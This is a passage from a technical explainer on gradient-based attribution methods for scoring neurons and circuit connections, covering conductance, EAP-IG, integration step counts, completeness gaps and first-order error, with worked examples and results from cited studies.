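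Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this mismatch by resetting neurons to their activations on a black image. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from these values, all at once, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. Completeness guarantees the correct sum only when the whole layer is reset. They used a difference between logits as the metric to avoid saturation at the output, and they warn that the two scores may differ more elsewhere because the gradient alone is vulnerable to saturation.

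### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a similar score for language models, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The path runs between the embeddings of two prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens. If z is the embedding of the actual prompt and z′ that of the contrasting one, the score of a connection from component u to component v is

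(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂z_v, evaluated at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′).

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts, and ∂L/∂z_v is the gradient with respect to the input of v. For a single neuron, the same recipe gives

(y′ − y) · (1/m) Σ_k (∂L/∂y)_k.

Arora and colleagues call this IG-inputs and compare it with conductance. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in that step, while EAP-IG first averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change. Apart from the sign, the two scores differ by the covariance along the path between the gradient and the neuron's rate of change, so they are equal if either the gradient or the rate of change is constant.

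Adding an input x to the running example shows the difference. As x goes from 0 to 1, neurons 1 and 2 have activation x. Neuron 3 has activation ReLU(2x − 1), so it stays off until x reaches 0.5. At x = 1 all three activations are 1, as before, so the exact effects are unchanged. The table lists removal effects, so conductance appears with its sign reversed.

| Neuron | Conductance | EAP-IG formula | Exact effect |
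|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5029 | +0.5029 | +0.6908 |
| 2 | +0.2515 | +0.2515 | +0.1669 |
| 3 | −0.1148 | −0.2682 | −0.0425 |

Neuron 3 switches on only when the network's confidence in the answer is already fairly high. Conductance uses only the small gradients from that part of the path, while EAP-IG also includes the larger gradients from before the neuron switches on. The conductances add up to the total change of 0.640, but the EAP-IG scores add up to only 0.486.

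Conductance ranks the neurons correctly here only by luck. If neuron 1 switches on late instead, the conductances become +0.676, +0.549 and −0.585, and neuron 3 ranks above neuron 2 again. The exact effects don't change, because they depend only on the activations at the actual input and on the later layers. Conductance also depends on how the earlier layers respond to inputs that the network never receives.

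Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled extension to hidden neurons and describe the path integral in EAP-IG as misspecified. But the EAP-IG formula has an advantage for estimating the effect of deactivating a neuron. For example, a neuron may be off at both ends of the path but rise to 1 and fall back to 0 in between. If the gradient is 2 while it rises and 0.5 while it falls, its conductance is 1.5. Setting the neuron to zero on the actual input changes nothing, because it is already off there, so EAP-IG's score of zero is correct.

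Hanna and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 32,491 such connections. They used the scores to choose a circuit, a small set of connections meant to account for the model's behaviour on a task. Then they gave every other connection its value on the contrasting prompt and measured faithfulness, which is how much of the original performance remained. They compared EAP-IG, using five steps, with activation patching and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections.

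The results varied considerably across six tasks. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from activation patching exceeded 0.8. The two gradient methods performed similarly on a test of gender bias. EAP-IG scored higher than EAP by about 0.1 on completing a range of years and by at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital. When the task was to choose a verb form that matched its subject, EAP circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections, because EAP missed the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. EAP-IG was also far ahead on naming the category of an object.

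Unlike attribution patching, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient of KL divergence is not zero on the blended inputs along the path. With this metric, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit for the category task with 2,000 connections, while circuits based on real activation patching did worse. So a faithful circuit is not proof that the scores used to find it are accurate. For example, the circuit may leave out components that hurt performance.

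Hanna and colleagues also compared the scores themselves with activation patching. The Pearson correlation was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP. But both methods had similar estimation errors, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG was better only among roughly the top 50 connections. Most connections hardly matter, so their order makes little difference to a circuit, and a Pearson correlation mainly reflects the few largest effects. These results therefore support EAP-IG more for finding the most important components than for ranking all of them.

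### The activation-path version

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, move activations directly, without changing the prompt. They mostly apply the method to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of values, few of them active at a time. They also use it for neurons. For a unit with activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of patching is

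(a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ_α ∂L/∂a, evaluated at αa + (1 − α)a′,

with N = 10 and α = 0, 0.1, … 0.9. The formula in the paper omits the factor 1/N, which makes no difference to the ranking.

As written, the formula moves one unit alone, so with enough steps it would give the exact effect. In practice, units move together. Marks and colleagues explain that any number of units that don't depend on each other can be computed in parallel, and that the amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. Hanna and colleagues describe running N passes for each sublayer, such as a block of attention heads or an MLP. Units in a sublayer don't affect each other's activations, but they do affect each other's gradients, because later layers combine their outputs nonlinearly. In the three-neuron network, none of the neurons feeds into another, yet moving them together changes the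 effect for neuron 2 from 0.167 to 0.331. The method therefore computes the whole-layer version, one sublayer at a time. The scores for each sublayer add up to the effect of patching that entire sublayer, not to the difference between the two prompts.

Sublayers have to be handled one at a time because fixing a later neuron's activation blocks the influence of earlier neurons through it. Software by Miller and colleagues changes all layers at once by blending each component's current output with its output on the contrasting prompt. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, this version did worse than EAP-IG on every task except completing names. Marks and colleagues' version did about as well as EAP-IG but needed more passes.

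The following table summarizes the differences.

| Version | What moves | Gradient multiplied by | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | That neuron | Its total change | No fixed total |
| Marks and colleagues | All units in a sublayer | Each unit's total change | Effect of replacing the sublayer |
| Conductance | The network's input | The neuron's change at each step | Total change, if no route bypasses the layer |
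| EAP-IG | The network's input | The neuron's total change | No fixed total |

Marks and colleagues checked their estimates on Pythia-70M, a small language model, by plotting them against exact effects for 30 prompts. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and in the early residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers. Averaging along the path improved the estimates considerably there. This suggests that moving units together does less harm than in the three-neuron network, at least for sparse features and a metric based on the difference between two log-probabilities.

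### A single step

With m = 1, the average over α = 1/m, …, 1 contains only the gradient at α = 1, where the neuron has its actual activation and the network its actual input. The removal effect is then

(b_i − a_i) · ∂L/∂a_i,

which is the first-order estimate behind gradient times activation and attribution patching. The single-neuron, whole-layer, conductance and EAP-IG versions all reduce to this formula, because their paths all end at the same point.

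The one-step result depends on which end of the path the sum includes. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, point out that a one-step sum starting at α = 0 instead gives the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the baseline. When the whole layer of the three-neuron network moves from zero, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 at the baseline, so the estimated effects are +1.5, +0.75 and −0.8. The neurons rank in the same order as with gradient times activation, but the effects are almost ten times as large.

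Marks and colleagues include the baseline end of the path in their formula, while Hanna and colleagues include the actual end. Hanna and colleagues therefore state that EAP-IG with one step is the same as attribution patching. But Arora and colleagues report that the version in a widely used benchmark takes its single step at the contrasting prompt. The next section covers how the error shrinks with more steps and how much computation they require.

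### Choosing a baseline

For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a network output close to zero, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. Requiring no signal rules out images made to fool the network, which can produce a near-zero output but contain patterns that would distort the scores.

These conditions are hard to meet for some networks. Cui and Fan studied an object detector that outputs box coordinates as well as labels, and it still produces boxes when the image is black. They argue that the choice of baseline should depend only on the input, and that the scores then explain the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, whatever the baseline output is.

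Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, compared baselines for computing conductance in MonoBERT, a language model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. A neutral baseline should bring the difference between the model's probabilities for "relevant" and "not relevant" to zero, so they measured this difference on 1,000 examples. Replacing all tokens with padding, the filler used to make texts equally long, reduced the difference from 1 to 0.21. Embeddings of zero reduced it only to 0.67, and replacing just the query had no effect. They chose padding, although it was not fully neutral.

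The baseline for a hidden layer can be zero or the layer's activations on a baseline input. Cui and Fan favor the second, since there may be no input that sets a whole layer to zero. But if the aim is to predict the effect of deactivating a neuron, the baseline should be the value to which the experimenter sets it. A layer path can start from any such value, while an input path can start only from the neuron's activation on some input. The input path's scores therefore correspond to patching from that input, and testing them by setting neurons to zero introduces an error that more steps can't remove.

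### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. In the three-neuron network, giving each neuron a third of 0.640 would be complete but would not rank them. Complete scores can't match all the separate exact effects when these don't add up to the joint effect. In this network, the exact effects add up to 0.815, as noted earlier, rather than 0.640. The scores can still be in the right order, but completeness doesn't ensure this.

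Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one input feature changes slightly, for example whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan. The user has to decide between two hypotheses using only the feature's score. The theorem covers all methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients are such a method, and so is SHAP, which is based on the same idea as Shapley–Shubik. For a sufficiently rich class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, any test based on these scores satisfies

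specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favorable model. Guessing at random achieves the same trade-off.

In a model with one input, completeness makes the score equal to L(x) − L(x′), whatever happens in between. If the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 and then falls steeply back to 0 at the actual input, the score is zero, although the output is very sensitive to small changes there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the actual input, some model has both. The plain gradient avoids this problem for small enough changes.

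The result extends beyond worst cases. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on real datasets and used the scores to judge which way a feature should change and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

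One reply is that the theorem addresses a different problem from ranking neurons by the effect of deactivating them. The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of values that the user is asking about. In deactivation, the baseline is the value in question, and the metric's response to small changes doesn't matter. In the one-input example, the score of zero correctly gives the effect of removal. A ranking also only has to order the neurons in one network, whereas the theorem is about tests that must work for every model in a large class.

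This reply is fully convincing only when one neuron changes alone, because its score then equals the exact effect. When many neurons change together, the scores may not rank them correctly, as neurons 2 and 3 show, and only a comparison with measured effects can confirm the ranking. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to get the answer, which for neurons means running it with them deactivated.

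Even an accurate ranking may not hold for other networks trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models can disagree about which feature matters more. The result limits what we can infer about the data or the task from a ranking of neurons in a single trained network, but it doesn't affect the ranking itself, because each exact effect has a definite value in that network.

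## How many integration steps are needed

For most networks, the integral in integrated gradients has no closed form, so programs approximate it by averaging the gradient at m points on the path. More points bring the average closer to the integral, but each point takes another forward and backward pass.

### The sum that replaces the integral

Divide the path from α = 0 (the baseline) to α = 1 (the actual value) into m equal intervals, and let g(α) be a neuron's gradient at point α. The approximation is

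∫₀¹ g(α) dα ≈ (1/m) · Σ_k g(α_k),

with one point α_k in each interval. The right-endpoint rule uses α_k = k/m, the left-endpoint rule (k − 1)/m, and the midpoint rule (k − ½)/m.

The exact removal effect of neuron 1 in the running example is 0.6908. As its activation moves from the baseline to its actual value, with the other neurons held fixed, the rate at which it lowers the loss falls from 1.575 to 0.157. The rules give the following estimates of the effect.

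| Steps | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.575 | 0.157 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 1.084 | 0.375 | 0.671 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.523 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.782 | 0.605 | 0.690 |

With one step, the left endpoint gives a value ten times as large as the right endpoint, so one-step results from two programs are comparable only if both use the same endpoint.

The error of an endpoint rule depends on how fast the gradient changes. Within an interval of width 1/m, the gradient differs from its value at the endpoint by at most K times the distance to that endpoint, where K is the steepest slope of g. This adds at most K/(2m²) to the error per interval, or K/(2m) over all m intervals. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, state the bound for a straight path on which many values change together:

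error ≤ L‖Δ‖²/(2m).

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the path and L limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. For neuron 1, the length is 1 and L is 2.25, so the bound with four steps is 0.281, compared with an actual error of 0.168. The bound is proportional to the square of the path length and inversely proportional to the number of steps.

The midpoint rule is more accurate because a steadily rising or falling gradient is above its midpoint value on one side of the midpoint and below it by the same amount on the other. These differences cancel, so only the curvature of g causes error. If M is the largest second derivative of g, the error is at most M/(24m²), so doubling the steps divides it by about four. To estimate neuron 1's effect to within 1%, four midpoints are enough, while the right-endpoint rule needs 103 steps. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left and right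 sums, also has an error of order 1/m².

Gauss–Legendre quadrature sets both the positions and the weights of its m points so that it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Two such points give 0.695 for neuron 1, which is about as accurate as four midpoints. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a network for graph data around this property. The network contains only polynomial operations, so the gradient along the path is a polynomial of known degree. With L blocks of layers, 2^(L−1) points give the exact integral, apart from rounding error.

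These error rates assume a smooth gradient. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump, and then the midpoint rule loses its advantage. For example, the function min(y, 1) with y = 3 and a baseline of zero has a gradient of 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, and the correct score is 1. Midpoint sums with 1, 2, 4 and 8 points give 0, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, so the error only halves each time the number of points doubles. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) found Gauss–Legendre quadrature consistently worse than an ordinary sum for the language models BERT and RoBERTa, whose gradients often change sharply over short parts of the path.

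Placing more points where the gradient changes quickly can also reduce the error. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, estimated where this happens from 200 images and used the same points for all other images. Their classifier's gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way from a black image to the actual one, where the picture becomes bright enough to recognize. With 16 points, the new spacing reduced the error in the sum of the scores from 71% to 40% of the total change in output. With 128 points, it made almost no difference (6.6% against 6.5%). The benefit was larger for a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image, where 16 chosen points did as well as 64 evenly spaced ones.

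### The completeness gap as a check

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and the total change in the metric, which takes two forward passes to measure. The exact integrals add up to this total, so the gap equals the sum of the scores' numerical errors. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps if the gap exceeds 5% of the total.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this sum. The estimates below are for the right-endpoint rule with two steps, with all three example neurons moving together.

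| Neuron | Two steps | Exact integral | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.363 | +0.662 | −0.298 |
| 2 | +0.182 | +0.331 | −0.149 |
| 3 | −0.194 | −0.353 | +0.159 |
| Sum | +0.351 | +0.640 | −0.288 |

The gap is 0.288, but the absolute errors add up to 0.607, and neuron 1's error alone is larger than the gap. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error. For example, errors of +0.3 and −0.3 in two neurons would cancel and leave no gap.

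The gap can also be small when the integration misses one neuron's contribution entirely. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide the conductance of a hidden neuron among the routes that pass through it. They studied one neuron in a classifier of handwritten digits, using 1,012 images of the digit 3. With eight steps, the gap for the whole network was below 1% of the change in output. Yet on 179 images, every route through the neuron scored exactly zero, because the neuron was off at all eight points. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images.

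A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the path measures the intended change. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer to the tokens of a medical question. It measured uncertainty as the width of the range between the lowest and highest probability that the model allows for the answer. In one case, adding a test result to the prompt reduced this width by 0.479. Drawing a path between the two prompts required aligning their tokens, which changed the width for the prompt without the result. The difference between the endpoints became an increase of 0.00264. The scores added up to 0.00265, which nearly matched this increase but not the original reduction.

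Some path methods have no fixed total to check the scores against. If each neuron moves along its own path, the scores don't generally add up to the joint effect, as Niwarthana and colleagues show for genetic variants. EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by a neuron's total change, has no fixed total either. The practical check for EAP-IG is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change.

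### Convergence of values and of rankings

A ranking can converge in far fewer steps than the scores. If each example neuron moves along its own path, one step evaluated at the right endpoint gives the order 1, 3, 2, the same as gradient times activation. Two steps give effects of +0.375, +0.117 and −0.061. This order is correct, but the value for neuron 1 is still 46% too low.

But a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. When the three neurons move together, the order is 1, 3, 2 for any number of steps. More steps can also make a score a worse estimate of the effect of deactivation. Neuron 2's exact effect is 0.167, but its score is 0.078 with one step and 0.182 with two, and it approaches 0.331 as the number of steps grows. Two steps come closest only because a numerical error happens to offset the error from moving the neurons together.

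Achara and colleagues also found, in a language model, that the ranking can appear reliable even when the scores fail to account for the change they are supposed to explain. They scored the tokens of four prompts twice, with different numbers of sampled points. With other questions as baselines, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.995, but the scores differed by 16% and missed the change by a median of 0.065, on a measure that ranges from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the correlation was 0.984 and the gap was 0.643.

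When the goal is to find the most important neurons, the overlap between the tops of two rankings is more informative than the correlation over all neurons. Liu and colleagues took the 10, 100 and 1,000 strongest routes through their neuron and compared them with those from a 512-step calculation. With 64 steps, the overlap exceeded 90% on the vast majority of images, and the errors in individual scores were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical score.

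### Step counts in practice

Researchers have studied step counts mainly for scores of a network's inputs. Makino and colleagues scored the words of 100 news articles that a large version of BERT had classified by topic. They measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in output, as a percentage of that change. The gap fell below 5% with 100 steps or fewer for about 60 articles, and with 1,000 steps or fewer for 98. But it could grow again with more steps, and even with 5,000 steps some articles had gaps above 700%. These large gaps may be partly due to dividing by the total change in output, since a small total makes any error look large.

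Makino and colleagues trace the differences between articles to the shape of the gradient. The gradient is near zero along most of the path and changes sharply in a short stretch, whose position and width vary from article to article. In one case, 870 steps caught a large spike that 270 steps had missed. They therefore recommend doubling the number of steps for each article separately until the error settles. Stopping the first time the error falls below 5% is less safe, because the next doubling might raise it again.

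Larger language models have needed similar numbers of steps for input scores. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for three of the models, but Qwen converged more slowly, and they used 1,000 steps for it. Wang and Atanasova needed only the five most important words of each input, so fewer steps might have been enough.

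Achara and colleagues used the most points. For one prompt, they calculated a separate path from each of 128 other prompts, using 512 points on 123 of the paths and 2,048 on the other five. Explaining that one prompt therefore took 73,216 gradient evaluations. They checked the gap for each path before averaging, so that errors on different paths could not cancel.

Studies of a model's internal components use far fewer steps. Hanna and colleagues scored connections in GPT-2 with five steps, and Marks and colleagues used ten for sparse features and neurons. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied EAP-IG with ten steps to models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to find which connections transmit the effect of a steering vector. This vector is added to a model's activations to make it refuse or answer a request. Each step adds a tenth of the vector's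 full strength, and the last step uses its full strength. Roughly the top 10% of connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. The ranking was useful, but we can't tell from this result whether five or twenty steps would have changed it.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compares eight-step integrated gradients with RelP, a version of gradient times activation that needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers during that pass. Both methods were used to rank the MLP neurons of Pythia-1B, a language model, by their contribution to choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. The rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both. This suggests that a single pass is enough to find candidates for this task,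 but two approximations can share the same errors.

| Study | What receives the scores | Steps | Support for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections in GPT-2 | 5 | Faithful circuits on most tasks |
| Yao and colleagues | MLP neurons in Pythia-1B | 8 | 44 of the top 50 match a one-pass method |
| Marks and colleagues | Sparse features and neurons | 10 | Close to exact effects in Pythia-70M |
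| Cheng and colleagues | Connections in 2B to 8B models | 10 | 10% of connections recover 85% of the effect |
| Liu and colleagues | Routes through a hidden neuron | 64 | Over 90% overlap with 512 steps |
| Wang and Atanasova | Input words in 7B and 8B models | 500 or 1,000 | Gap levels off |
| Achara and colleagues | Prompt tokens in a 3B model | 512 to 2,048 | Gap below a set limit for every path checked |

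A higher step count isn't always better. Circuit studies usually compare two similar prompts, while input scores often start from an empty or neutral baseline. The path in circuit studies is therefore likely to be shorter, and the error bound grows with the square of the path's length. Circuit studies also mainly need a ranking, while several of the input studies aimed for accurate sums. Even so, a short path through hidden activations isn't always easy to integrate. For interactions between attention heads in an image classifier, Liu and colleagues needed 512 steps to reduce the gap to 0.2% for one class of images, and the same number of steps left a gap of 1.1% for another.

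### Random points and telescoping differences

A program can also choose the points on the path at random. The estimate is unbiased, but its typical error falls only as 1/√m. For neuron 1, the estimate from a single random point has a standard deviation of 0.42. Reducing this to 1% of the effect takes about 3,700 random points, compared with four midpoints.

Random points are more useful for averages over many examples. Expected Gradients, the method Achara and colleagues used for their main experiments, draws a new baseline and a new position on the path for each sample. Suppose a thousand examples each contain a neuron like neuron 1. One random point per example gives an average effect with a typical error of 0.013, while one right endpoint per example gives 0.157 no matter how many examples there are. The random version takes only one more forward pass per example than gradient times activation.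 Averaging works only if the scores keep their signs, because taking absolute values or squares first turns the random errors into a bias. Random sampling can still require many points. With 1,024 baseline prompts and 1,024 samples, the rankings for one of the models failed the researchers' stability test, and they had to average three such sets.

Telescoping differences avoid the numerical error in another way. Instead of multiplying a gradient by the length of each step, they use the observed change in the metric:

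[L(α₁) − L(α₀)] + [L(α₂) − L(α₁)] + … + [L(α_m) − L(α_{m−1})] = L(α_m) − L(α₀).

All the intermediate values cancel, so the result is exact for any number of steps. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this to divide the probability of a predicted token among a language model's layers. The method applies the model's final output stage to the hidden state after each chosen layer and records how much the probability changes from one chosen layer to the next. The totals were identical with 4 and 64 steps, while the usual gradient sum with m steps left a gap of order 1/m. The method needs no gradients, but it leaves out any effect a layer has through the attention and MLP blocks above it.

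For a single neuron, telescoping means switching it off and measuring the change in output. When many neurons change together, the output change observed at each step has to be divided among them, which again requires gradients. One rule divides it in proportion to each neuron's gradient times its change in activation. In the three-neuron network, this gives the exact whole-layer scores in one step, because the neurons' shares stay the same along the path. In most networks the shares change, so the result depends on the number of steps. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) finds such a dependence in IDGI, a method that also uses observed changes in output. IDGI's derivation relies on a Taylor approximation that holds only when the output changes little from one step to the next. With the proportional rule, the scores add up to the correct total for any number of steps, so the completeness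 gap can no longer be used to detect errors in the division.

### The cost compared with exact removal

Moving all neurons together along one path takes m forward and m backward passes, about as much computation as 3m forward passes. Giving each of N neurons its own path takes Nm forward and Nm backward passes. The table compares the computation needed for these two methods and for exact removal on the 458,752 MLP neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with one input and ten steps. It leaves out the small amount of computation needed to record baseline activations and the computation saved by reusing earlier layers.

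| Method | Equivalent forward passes | Time at 100 passes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 0.03 seconds |
| One path for the whole network | 30 | 0.3 seconds |
| One path for each of 32 layers | 960 | 10 seconds |
| Exact removal of every neuron | 458,753 | 76 minutes |
| One path for each neuron | 13,762,560 | 38 hours |

Separate paths take thirty times as much computation as exact removal, which they only approximate. A joint path saves computation only if three times the number of steps is smaller than the number of neurons to be measured. For a layer of 128 neurons, 64 steps take as much computation as 192 forward passes, while removing each neuron in turn takes 129.

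In a large model, a joint path with five to ten steps is a reasonable choice when the gradient at the actual input is close to zero but the metric changes considerably on the way to the baseline. Hundreds of steps are harder to justify for ranking neurons. Going from 10 to 500 steps on one path takes about as much computation as 1,470 forward passes, which could instead measure the exact effects of 1,470 promising neurons without the error from moving neurons together.

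Some studies of large models use only one step because they score every neuron on many examples. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed seven models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters on seven tasks. They judged that integration would take too much computation at this scale, so they used gradient times activation, with the probability of the correct answer as the metric. Setting the top 0.5% of neurons to zero reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on school mathematics from 80.1% to 0.8%, while removing as many random neurons reduced it to 74.9%. One step was therefore enough to find a set of several thousand neurons that the model needed. The test gives little evidence about the order within that set, where additional steps would be most likely to matter.

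## When the first-order estimate is accurate

The first-order estimate treats the metric as linear between a neuron's actual activation and its baseline. It is accurate when the metric is nearly linear over that range, and its error grows with how much the metric curves.

### The error as a Taylor remainder

Let L(m) be the metric as a function of one neuron's gate m, with everything downstream recomputed. The exact effect is L(0) − L(1) and the estimate is −L′(1). Integration by parts gives the difference between them:

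exact effect − estimate = ∫₀¹ m · L″(m) dm.

The error is therefore a weighted sum of the curvature along the path, with the most weight near m = 1, where the neuron is on. If the curvature is constant, the integral is ½L″. By the chain rule, L″ is the second derivative of the metric with respect to the activation, multiplied by (a_i − b_i)², so the leading error is proportional to the square of the change in activation. Halving the change divides the error by about four but the estimate only by two, so the relative error also falls by about half.

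The formula also gives the direction of the error. The exact effect is above the estimate if the metric curves upward along the whole path, and below it if the metric curves downward throughout.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same expansion and bounds the error that remains after the leading term. If the second derivative changes by at most K per unit of activation, this remaining error is at most K·|b_i − a_i|³/6. The bound requires a smooth network, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose slope jumps. Softmax is smooth, normalization layers are smooth unless their input has almost no variance, and the third derivative of GELU never exceeds 0.78 in absolute value.

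Zhang and Wang estimated K for attention heads from the curvature at three points on each path. The limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The limit can fail because the three points may miss the part of the path where the curvature changes fastest. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the median K was several hundred times larger than in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

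### Exact and inexact cases

The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the gate all the way from on to off. The simplest case is a last-layer neuron that feeds directly into the logits, when the metric is one logit or the difference between two. Most language models normalize their activations just before computing the logits, so even their last-layer neurons meet this condition only approximately.

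Zero curvature at the actual activation does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In the earlier example of min(y, 1) at y = 2, the first and second derivatives are both zero, yet the estimate misses the whole effect.

The estimate is inexact for the same last-layer neurons when the metric is the log-loss. In the running example, the errors are 0.534, 0.089 and 0.041 for neurons 1, 2 and 3. Predicting these errors as half the curvature gives 0.223, 0.056 and 0.063. The predicted errors are too low for neurons 1 and 2 because the curvature rises as the network becomes less certain of the answer, and too high for neuron 3 because removing it makes the network more certain.

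The three errors are identical to the KL divergences after removal that the section on squared gradients listed. This is true of any neuron that feeds directly into the logits. With logits z_k, the log-loss is

log Σ_k e^(z_k) − z_correct.

The second term is linear and adds no error. The error in the first term is the gap between the function and its tangent, which equals the KL divergence between the intact network's probabilities and those without the neuron. Since KL divergence can't be negative, the loss after removing such a neuron is never lower than estimated. The estimate therefore understates the importance of helpful neurons and overstates the harm done by harmful ones, which is why neuron 3 moves ahead of neuron 2 in the estimated ranking.

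In a ReLU network without biases, the first-order estimates for a layer have the correct sum, but each estimate can be wrong. By the conservation law described in the section on SNIP, the products a_i·∂z/∂a_i in a layer add up to the logit z, so the estimates add up to exactly −z, the effect of switching off the whole layer. For example, suppose neurons A, B and C have activations 3, 1 and 2.5, and the logit is ReLU(A − B) + C = 4.5.

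| Neuron | Estimated effect on the logit | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum of the three | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| All three removed | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The estimates have the correct sum but rank A above C, although removing C has the larger effect. Removing A lowers the ReLU's input by 3, but the output can fall by only 2, to 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here when the whole layer moves from zero, because the gradient is constant along that path.

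### Where the curvature comes from

Curvature can come from the metric or from any nonlinear operation between the neuron and the output. The table gives a small example of each main source. The attention examples assume a head with two positions to attend to.

| Source | Change | Estimated result | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss with a confident answer | Neuron 1 removed | Loss +0.157 | +0.691 |
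| KL divergence | Neuron 1 removed | Divergence 0 | +0.534 |
| Attention weight of 0.99 | Score falls by 6 | Weight −0.059 | −0.793 |
| Attention weight of 0.5 | Score falls by 6 | Weight −1.5 | −0.498 |
| ReLU unit with input 2 | Input falls by 3 | Output −3 | −2 |
| ReLU unit with input −1 | Input rises by 3 | Output 0 | +2 |
| Normalization | Half of the squared signal removed | Output −0.354 | −0.707 |

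**Output probabilities.** If the metric is the probability of the correct answer instead of its logarithm, the estimate can be too small or too large, depending on the starting probability. Removing neuron 1 lowers the probability by 0.473, while the estimate is 0.148. For a network that starts at a probability of 0.5, the slope is steepest and the estimate is too large. Using the difference between two logits avoids the curvature that causes these errors, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this metric depends on which wrong answer the experimenter chooses, and that the choice may not be meaningful if several answers are plausible. They used the log-probability, and when they compared three metrics on a name-completion task, the choice of metric seemed to make little difference to the ranking.

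With KL divergence, the gradient is zero at the unmodified network, so the first-order estimate is also zero, which is too low by the full size of the effect. The estimate is zero for accuracy too, because a small enough change in an activation doesn't alter any answer.

**Softmax attention.** An attention head computes a score for each earlier position from two vectors, a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises or falls. The curve is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1, so a gradient taken there underestimates the effect of any change large enough to leave the flat part. A gradient taken in the steep middle overestimates the effect of a large change, and the estimated weight can fall below zero, as in the table.

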